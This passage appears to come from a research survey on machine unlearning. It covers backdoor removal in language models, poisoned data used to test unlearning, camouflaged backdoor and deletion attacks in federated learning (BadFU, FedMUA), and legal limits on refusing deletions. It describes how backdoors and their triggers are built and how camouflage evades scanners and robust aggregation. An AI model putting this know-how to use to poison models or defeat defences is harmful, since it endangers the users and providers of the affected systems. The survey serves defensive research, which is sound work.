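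### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) found that removing one backdoor from a language model can also suppress others. The experiments used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with up to eight backdoors in each. The backdoors made the model switch to French or German, write something positive or negative, use only upper or lower case, or produce a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Every trigger was a sequence of three rare words.

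To remove a backdoor, they continued training on ordinary web text. In 1% of the samples they inserted the trigger but kept the normal continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. Twenty training steps, or about 84 million tokens, were enough.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case ones also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers did not suppress it, so the French backdoor had not just faded with more training. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception, remaining almost fully active in all the models when Bouger and colleagues removed other types.

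Backdoors from different stages of training also affected one another. Gaperon's developers inserted its French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing either language backdoor also removed the other and weakened the lower-case one.

Bouger and colleagues explain this by comparing how each removal changes the model's internal activations. Removing backdoor A suppresses backdoor B when it shifts the activations in much the same way as removing B directly. The distance between the two shifts closely tracked how active B remained, with average rank correlations of 0.875 to 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.721 in the larger Gaperon model. But measuring this distance requires B's trigger, so a provider cannot use it to check whether an unknown backdoor has been removed.

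Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of suppressing any that an attacker has planted. The developer would not need to know the attacker's trigger, but the method would work only if the attacker's backdoor were similar enough to the planted ones. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that their models may simply have learned to ignore groups of three rare words. An attacker could use another form of trigger, or design a backdoor that requires a very different shift in activations to remove.

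### Poison as a test of unlearning methods

Poisoned data is useful for testing unlearning methods because the tester knows which effect should disappear. Pawelczyk and colleagues train a model on partly poisoned data, measure the poison's effect, then unlearn all the poisoned examples and measure the effect again. Data owners similarly use backdoors to check whether a provider has deleted their data, but Pawelczyk and colleagues run the deletion themselves to check whether the algorithm works.

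Gaussian poison is especially practical for this. The tester adds noise $\xi$ of scale $\varepsilon$ to an image and keeps a record of it. After training, the tester calculates

$$I = \frac{g \cdot \xi}{\varepsilon\|g\|},$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels of the original image. If the model does not depend on the noise, $I$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one ResNet-18, the mean was 0.346 away from zero before unlearning and 0.234 away after continued training with noise. This shift is far too small to identify a single image reliably. But the average over 750 images has a standard error of only about 0.037, so the remaining shift is more than six standard errors from zero.

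Preparing this poison for the ResNet-18 takes about half a minute, compared with half an hour for targeted poison and a week for indiscriminate poison. Testing with it also doesn't require training the hundreds of shadow models that the strongest membership inference tests need. The standard membership test that Pawelczyk and colleagues tried detected few training images even before unlearning, so most of the unlearning methods appeared to pass it. Targeted poison is a less dependable test because it worked on only about 30% of the pictures they tried, and a poison that never worked can't be used to check whether the model has unlearned it.

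If the poison's effect remains after unlearning but is absent from a model retrained without the poisoned data, the method has not fully removed the data's influence. The method might still work on ordinary records, since some poisons move the parameters much further than clean data do. This objection is weaker for Gaussian poison, which keeps the original labels and barely affects performance.

A pass is harder to interpret. Continued training came close to passing the indiscriminate test while leaving the Gaussian poison in place. As with WMDP, a broken model can also pass, so the tester has to check accuracy. Bouger and colleagues found that a backdoor trigger can stop working after training that never targeted it, so the loss of the trigger does not show that the model has forgotten the examples that taught it the backdoor. Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend using several kinds of poison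 alongside existing tests, or choosing unlearning methods with proven guarantees.

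## How one defence can weaken another

Some of the defences described so far interfere with each other when used together. One may need data that another deletes, or may remove a signal that another relies on. Researchers have measured a few of these conflicts. Others follow from how the methods work, but no experiment seems to have tested those defences together.

### Request checks need data that the provider should not keep

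To check deletion requests, a provider has to keep either its training data or fingerprints of that data. But the GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Under Article 11, a company does not have to keep extra information just to identify people who later exercise their rights.

How serious this is depends on the unlearning method. SISA retrains on stored data, so a provider that uses it has to keep the training data anyway and the check doesn't require storing anything extra. But if a provider runs gradient ascent on whatever data users submit, it could delete its training data once training ends, and the request check may be its only reason to keep them.

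Fingerprints reveal less than the data, but an ordinary hash does not hide a record that someone can guess. For example, there are ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that tests a billion hashes per second can try them all in ten seconds. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

The provider must also decide whether to keep the fingerprint after a deletion. Keeping it lets the provider recognise the same photograph if another user uploads it, but the provider then still holds a trace of someone who asked to be forgotten. This conflict is an inference from the rules and from how fingerprinting works, and no experiment shows how much protection a provider loses by keeping less.

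### Backdoor screening removes the marks that users rely on

Users can plant a trigger in their data to test whether the data was later deleted, but a screening tool cannot distinguish that trigger from an attacker's backdoor. Sommer and colleagues measured part of this conflict and found that backdoor defences made users' triggers less reliable, although the test still worked.

In the tests of these marks, 5% of users marked half of their data. If all users contribute equally, 2.5% of the training data carries a trigger, which is more than attackers needed in several of the poisoning experiments. But each user has a different trigger, so each trigger appears in much less of the data.

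Stricter screening would stop honest users from using the test. If the provider exempts marked data from screening, an attacker can register a backdoor as a mark. An independent auditor could record the marks before training and limit how many each account may use, but this is untested.

Screening may also expose other people. Outlier filters flag unusual or mislabelled data, so removing that data before training could cause the onion effect that Carlini and colleagues measured.

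### Verification gives someone both versions of the model

Several verification methods, such as UnlearnGuard, compare the model before and after the deletion, and so do the attacks that recover deleted data. Nobody appears to have measured how much more data leaks when a provider gives auditors access to both versions.

The trigger test conflicts less with privacy than the other tests do because it needs only the predicted label. A provider can hide the probabilities to limit leakage and still let users count how often their triggers work. Verification by membership inference usually needs the probabilities.

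### Waiting to delete

Processing deletions in batches makes each one harder to detect, but the data stay in use while the provider waits for the batch to fill.

*ERASER* (Hu, Lou and colleagues, 2023) examines this choice for a live service that uses SISA. If the service stops answering queries until it has retrained the affected shard, every deletion causes a delay, and an attacker can block the service by sending a new deletion request each time retraining ends. If the service keeps using the old model during retraining, its answers still depend on the withdrawn data. This gives anyone more time to test whether a record was in the training set, and any poisoned data that the provider meant to remove keeps affecting the model.

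The delay from stopping the service is easy to calculate when deletion requests arrive at regular intervals. Suppose retraining a shard takes $r$ minutes and a deletion request arrives every $t$ minutes, with $r \le t$. A query has a chance of $r/t$ of arriving during a retraining and then waits $r/2$ minutes on average. The average wait over all queries is

$$\frac{r}{t}\cdot\frac{r}{2} = \frac{r^2}{2t}.$$

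With ten minutes of retraining and one request an hour, the average wait is 50 seconds. Doubling the retraining time quadruples the wait.

ERASER avoids most of this delay by using the old model only when the pending deletions cannot change the answer. Deleting a record can change only the vote of the shard that holds it. Suppose 12 of 20 shard models answer "cat", five "dog" and three "fox", and deletions are pending in two of the "cat" shards and one "fox" shard. In the worst case, all three switch to "dog" after retraining. "Cat" still wins by ten votes to eight, so the service can answer immediately. If deletions were instead pending in four "cat" shards, "dog" could win by nine to eight, and the query would have to wait.

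More generally, let $n_a$ be the number of votes for the winning class $a$ and $n_b$ the number for a rival $b$. Among the shards with pending deletions, $\gamma_1$ voted for $a$ and $\gamma_3$ voted for neither class. The answer is safe if, for every rival,

$$2\gamma_1 + \gamma_3 \le n_a - n_b - \mathbb{1}[b < a].$$

A shard that switches from $a$ to $b$ narrows the gap by two votes, and one that switches from a third class to $b$ narrows it by one. The last term accounts for ties, which go to the class listed first.

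Hu and colleagues simulated 5,000 requests, including 500 deletions, to a service with 20 shards. The table gives the average wait for an answer, with the number of shard retrainings in parentheses. All three versions of ERASER in the table keep answering safe queries while retraining runs in the background.

| Dataset | Stop and retrain | ERASER, retraining at once | ERASER, retraining when a query fails the check | ERASER, retraining when over 5% of queries fail |
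|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 14.7 s (500) | 0.01 s (500) | 0.14 s (412) | 3.1 s (350) |
| MNIST | 21.3 s (500) | 0.03 s (500) | 0.13 s (447) | 2.9 s (377) |
| SVHN | 107.6 s (500) | 0.17 s (500) | 0.74 s (429) | 16.0 s (345) |
| Imagenette | 1,388 s (500) | 14.8 s (500) | 45.2 s (476) | 522 s (405) |

Retraining immediately gives the shortest waits but saves no computation. Waiting for more queries to fail avoids up to 31% of retrainings. (One passage in the paper gives the saving as 69%, but that is the share of retrainings that remained.) The comparison is somewhat favourable to ERASER because deletion requests arrived, on average, as fast as the service could retrain one shard, and few real services are likely to be that busy.

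The privacy guarantee assumes that customers see only the final label. If the service also returns probabilities, the old model's probabilities can reveal a record that is waiting for deletion, even when the label is safe. A customer whose query takes much longer than usual may also be able to infer that a deletion is pending and might affect the answer.

ERASER also gives attackers a new way to waste computation. Random noise makes the shard models disagree, so queries with noisy images fail the check more often and trigger more retraining. Hu and colleagues also tested deletion requests deliberately spread across the shards. These lengthened the waits and brought the number of retrainings close to the maximum, which gives some experimental support to the attack on SISA described earlier. They suggest keeping shard assignments secret and rejecting queries with very low confidence.

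Waiting can also mislead honest users. A user who tests her trigger before the provider has processed the batch will find that it still works and may accuse the provider of ignoring her request. To avoid this, the provider would have to give each user a date after which the test is fair.

### Differential privacy also hides evidence from the user

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a model about one person's data, and this includes the person herself. Suppose the guarantee covers all of a user's records together, and she accepts a chance $\alpha$ of accusing an honest provider. Her verdict depends only on the model, so the definition gives

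$$\Pr[\text{she accuses a provider that kept her data}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta.$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, she would catch a dishonest provider at most 0.27% of the time. Sending more queries does not help, because the bound applies to everything the model can reveal.

Many implementations of differential privacy protect one record at a time, so their guarantee is much weaker for a group of records. For ten marked records, $\varepsilon$ rises from 1 to 10, and the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ rises from 2.7 to about 22,000. This bound is too loose to limit a test that looks for all ten marks, so the marks may remain detectable. For the same reason, the guarantee offers little assurance against an attacker who has planted hundreds of poisoned images. These limits follow from the definition and do not predict how well a particular test or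 attack would work.

A user might not mind losing the test if the guarantee holds, since the model then hardly depends on her data. But she has to trust that the provider added the noise, and she still cannot tell whether the provider kept her file or used it in another model.

The loss of accuracy is better established, as Wu and colleagues showed in a language-model experiment. ERASER considers using differential privacy to keep answers stable while deletions are pending, but rejects it because the noise would reduce accuracy, the guarantee would weaken as pending deletions accumulated, and the result would be approximate unlearning, not the exact unlearning the system was meant to provide.

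### Exact unlearning strengthens camouflage attacks

Exact unlearning can make camouflage attacks more effective. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, UBA-Inf succeeded far more often after SISA, an exact method, than after gradient ascent, although their own attack worked about equally well with both.

*BadFU* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison in federated learning. In each round, participants, called clients, compute updates on their own data, and the server averages these updates and sends back the new model.

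The main experiments used five clients, and the malicious one held most of the images from the attacker's target class. It added a small patch to some of its images and gave them the target label. As camouflage, it added the same patch to other images but kept their correct labels. Preparing the camouflage requires no gradients or copy of the model. After training, the client asked the server to remove the camouflage.

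The table shows how often the model assigned images containing the patch to the target class. FedEraser, an approximate method, uses stored updates from earlier rounds to estimate how training would have gone without the deleted data.

| Dataset | Network | Before deletion | After FedEraser | After full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Two-layer network | 24.1% | 90.4% | 97.0% |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 19.9% | 68.6% | 92.0% |
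| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 21.6% | 90.8% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 11.3% | 49.2% | 91.0% |

Full retraining made the backdoor stronger than FedEraser did in every comparison Lu and colleagues report, including with another type of trigger and other ways of dividing the data. SIFU, a certified method that adds noise, did not prevent the attack either. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate rose from 14.7% to 85.6%.

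This evidence does not justify treating approximate unlearning as a defence. A backdoor that works 49% of the time is still dangerous, and it is probably weaker after FedEraser because some of the camouflage's influence remains. An honest client would want that influence removed. Exact unlearning also remains the better choice against the withdrawal of helpful data and backdoors designed for later removal.

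The attack has limits. Before the deletion, the trigger already worked on about a fifth of the images in three of the four cases, and on 39.6% with CIFAR-100 when the amounts of camouflage and poison were equal. Doubling the camouflage lowered this to 26.8%. The attacker also controlled one of only five clients, which might be realistic for a group of hospitals but not for a service with millions of phones.

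### What the server cannot see in federated unlearning

Federated learning makes several of these conflicts worse because the server never receives the training data. When a client requests a deletion, the server has no original data to check the submitted records against. Clients could send hashes of their data before training begins. The server could then detect records that a client alters later, but not BadFU's camouflage, because the client did use it for training.

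The server can still look for suspicious updates. Robust aggregation reduces the influence of unusual updates, for example by taking the median of the clients' values for each parameter instead of the mean. Lu and colleagues tested two such rules, and the backdoor stayed weak only until the deletion. With the median on CIFAR-10, its success rate then rose from 6.6% to 96.3%. The server applies these rules during training, when the camouflage makes the malicious client's updates look harmless. The backdoor scanner Neural Cleanse also failed to find the backdoor, and in one test it wrongly flagged a class in a clean model.

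Individual updates can reveal private data, so many federated systems hide them with secure aggregation. Suppose two hospitals want to send the values 3 and 5, and agree on a secret random number, 40. One adds it and sends 43, and the other subtracts it and sends −35. The server adds the two numbers and gets the correct total, 8, but can't tell what either hospital contributed. Real protocols do this for every parameter and for many clients at once.

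Secure aggregation would hinder a defence against the attack described in *FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's example, several banks train a shared credit model, and one of them wants a rival's customer to receive a bad rating. That bank finds which of its own training records most affect the customer's result and changes them to look more like the customer's data. It then asks the server to unlearn the changed features.

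Two malicious clients carried out the attack with requests covering 0.3% of the data. When all clients had similar data, the attack succeeded against an average of 91% of targets in a set of shopping records, 84% in MNIST and 93% in CIFAR-10. When the data differed between clients, the rates fell to 70%, 49% and 84%. On a real credit-score dataset, the average was 55%. Robust aggregation made little difference, but the attack became much weaker as the number of honest clients grew.

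Chen and colleagues noticed that malicious clients sent unusually large gradients in the early rounds of unlearning. Their defence finds these gradients and shrinks them to a tenth of their size. This reduced the attack's success to 35% on the shopping records, 15% on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10. The server has to see each client's gradient to do this, but secure aggregation would hide it. Secure aggregation would also hide the information that most simple forms of robust aggregation need. A client could prove cryptographically that its update is below a size limit without revealing the update, but this would take more computation. Chen and colleagues did not test their defence with secure aggregation, so the conflict is inferred.

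*EFU* (2025) hides from the server that a client is unlearning. The client computes the unlearning update itself and encrypts it, and the server combines it with the other clients' updates. This protects clients from a server that would ignore their requests. But the server also seems unable to check, limit or delay those requests, since it doesn't know which updates contain one.

Repairing a federated model after an attack can depend on access to individual clients' updates. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, use a short window of the malicious clients' past updates to work out which changes to reverse. They report that this reduces the attack's success to near zero and restores the model in far fewer rounds than retraining. But the server must know which clients were malicious and have stored their individual updates,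 which secure aggregation is designed to hide from it. Attackers can also target the repair. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes an attack in which malicious clients subtly change their updates to disrupt unlearning while evading detection, and proposes two unlearning methods to resist it.

Verification is easier in one respect, because clients have their own copies of the model. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) describes a test in which the model's loss on a marked set of examples should be high again after a successful deletion. A client can run this test on its own computer without sending its data to an auditor. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* that verification should be built into federated unlearning systems from the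 start, and propose a framework that specifies who verifies a deletion and what they measure.

The same access helps attackers, because every client that receives the model before and after a deletion has both sets of parameters. Updates from many other clients may blur the difference between the two sets, but there is little robust evidence on how much protection this gives.

The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes four kinds of defence as complementary: detecting harmful updates, verifying deletions, reducing what attackers can infer, and protecting communication with cryptography. They address different threats, but one can weaken another. The more completely a system hides each client's update, the less its server can do to detect a harmful one.

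The server could also stop the simplest camouflage attacks by leaving out the rest of a client's data whenever that client asks to delete some of it. But with five clients, an honest deletion request could then remove a fifth of the group's data.

### When a provider may refuse a deletion

A provider that finds a request suspicious has limited grounds for refusing it. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their personal data erased in several situations, such as when they withdraw the consent on which the processing was based or when the company no longer needs the data. The exceptions include freedom of expression, legal obligations and legal claims, but there is no general exception for protecting a model's accuracy.

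Under Article 12, a company with reasonable doubts about who is making a request can ask for more information to confirm the person's identity. This helps against someone who submits a request in a rival's name, but not against an attacker who deletes his own records. The company can also charge a reasonable fee or refuse when a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", particularly because it is repetitive, but it has to prove that this applies. An unusual gradient would probably not be enough proof. A long series of requests from one account might be, though a person who deletes photographs one at a time may have an innocent reason.

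The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which applies very similar rules, advises organisations not to treat a request as unfounded or excessive just because AI makes it harder to fulfil or the person's motive is unclear. This advice is a problem for any request check that relies on guessing motives.

However, attack papers sometimes overstate the attacker's rights. BadFU, which gives a hospital as its example of a client, assumes that the malicious client can rely on the GDPR to have its camouflage removed. But the right to erasure belongs to the patients, not the hospital. Similarly, a picture of a deer is usually not personal data about the person who uploaded it. The provider could therefore set conditions, such as a waiting period or a backdoor scan, for many of the deletions in these experiments. It would have much less freedom with medical scans or photographs of faces.

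The rules on timing leave some room for batches. Article 17 of the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", although Hu and colleagues describe the regulation as requiring immediate erasure. Article 12 gives a company one month to tell the person what it has done, and up to two more months for complex or numerous requests if it explains the delay within the first month. A weekly batch would probably be acceptable in most cases, but retraining once a year would not.

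These duties may cover the trained model as well as the stored data, depending on whether personal data can be obtained from the model. According to the European Data Protection Board's opinion of December 2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining that data from it, through deliberate extraction or ordinary queries, is insignificant. Comparison attacks complicate this test, since two released versions can together reveal a record that neither reveals alone. The opinion also mentions letting people report that a model has memorised or reproduced their data, so that the developer can assess unlearning as a remedy.

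France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gave more practical advice in 2025. A developer that still has the training data can retrain the model periodically to handle several requests at once. If retraining would be disproportionate, the developer can consider other measures, such as filtering the model's outputs. Output filters offer no protection once the model's weights are public.

These rules limit when a provider can keep data, but it can still grant a suspicious contributor's deletion request and also stop training on that contributor's other records. It may also be able to keep evidence of an attack, stored separately from the model, if it needs that evidence for a legal claim.

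### Defences and attacks compared

In the table, an asterisk marks an effect inferred from how the methods work rather than measured in an experiment. "Harms" means the defence makes the attack easier or interferes with another protection against it. The table leaves out knowledge that remains in language models after unlearning and the incomplete repair of poisoned models, which depend mainly on the unlearning algorithm.

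| Defence | Altered requests | Camouflaged poison | Forced retraining | Comparing versions | Exposing other people | False deletion claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash check | Helps* | No effect* | No effect* | No effect* | No effect* | No effect* |
| Backdoor and outlier screening | No effect* | Helps in part | Untested | Untested | Harms* | Harms |
| Accuracy test after each update | Helps* | Little effect | No effect* | No effect* | No effect* | No effect* |
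| Returning only labels | Helps* | No effect* | No effect* | Helps | Helps | No effect on trigger tests* |
| Batching deletions | Untested | Untested | Helps* | Helps | Helps* | Harms* |
| Differential privacy in training | Untested | Untested | Untested | Helps | Helps | Harms* |
| Exact retraining | Helps* | Harms | Harms* | Depends on the model | No effect | No effect* |
| Private trigger marks | No effect* | Harms* | No effect* | Untested | No effect* | Helps |
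| Encrypted client updates, as in EFU | Harms* | Harms* | Untested | Helps* | Untested | Helps* |
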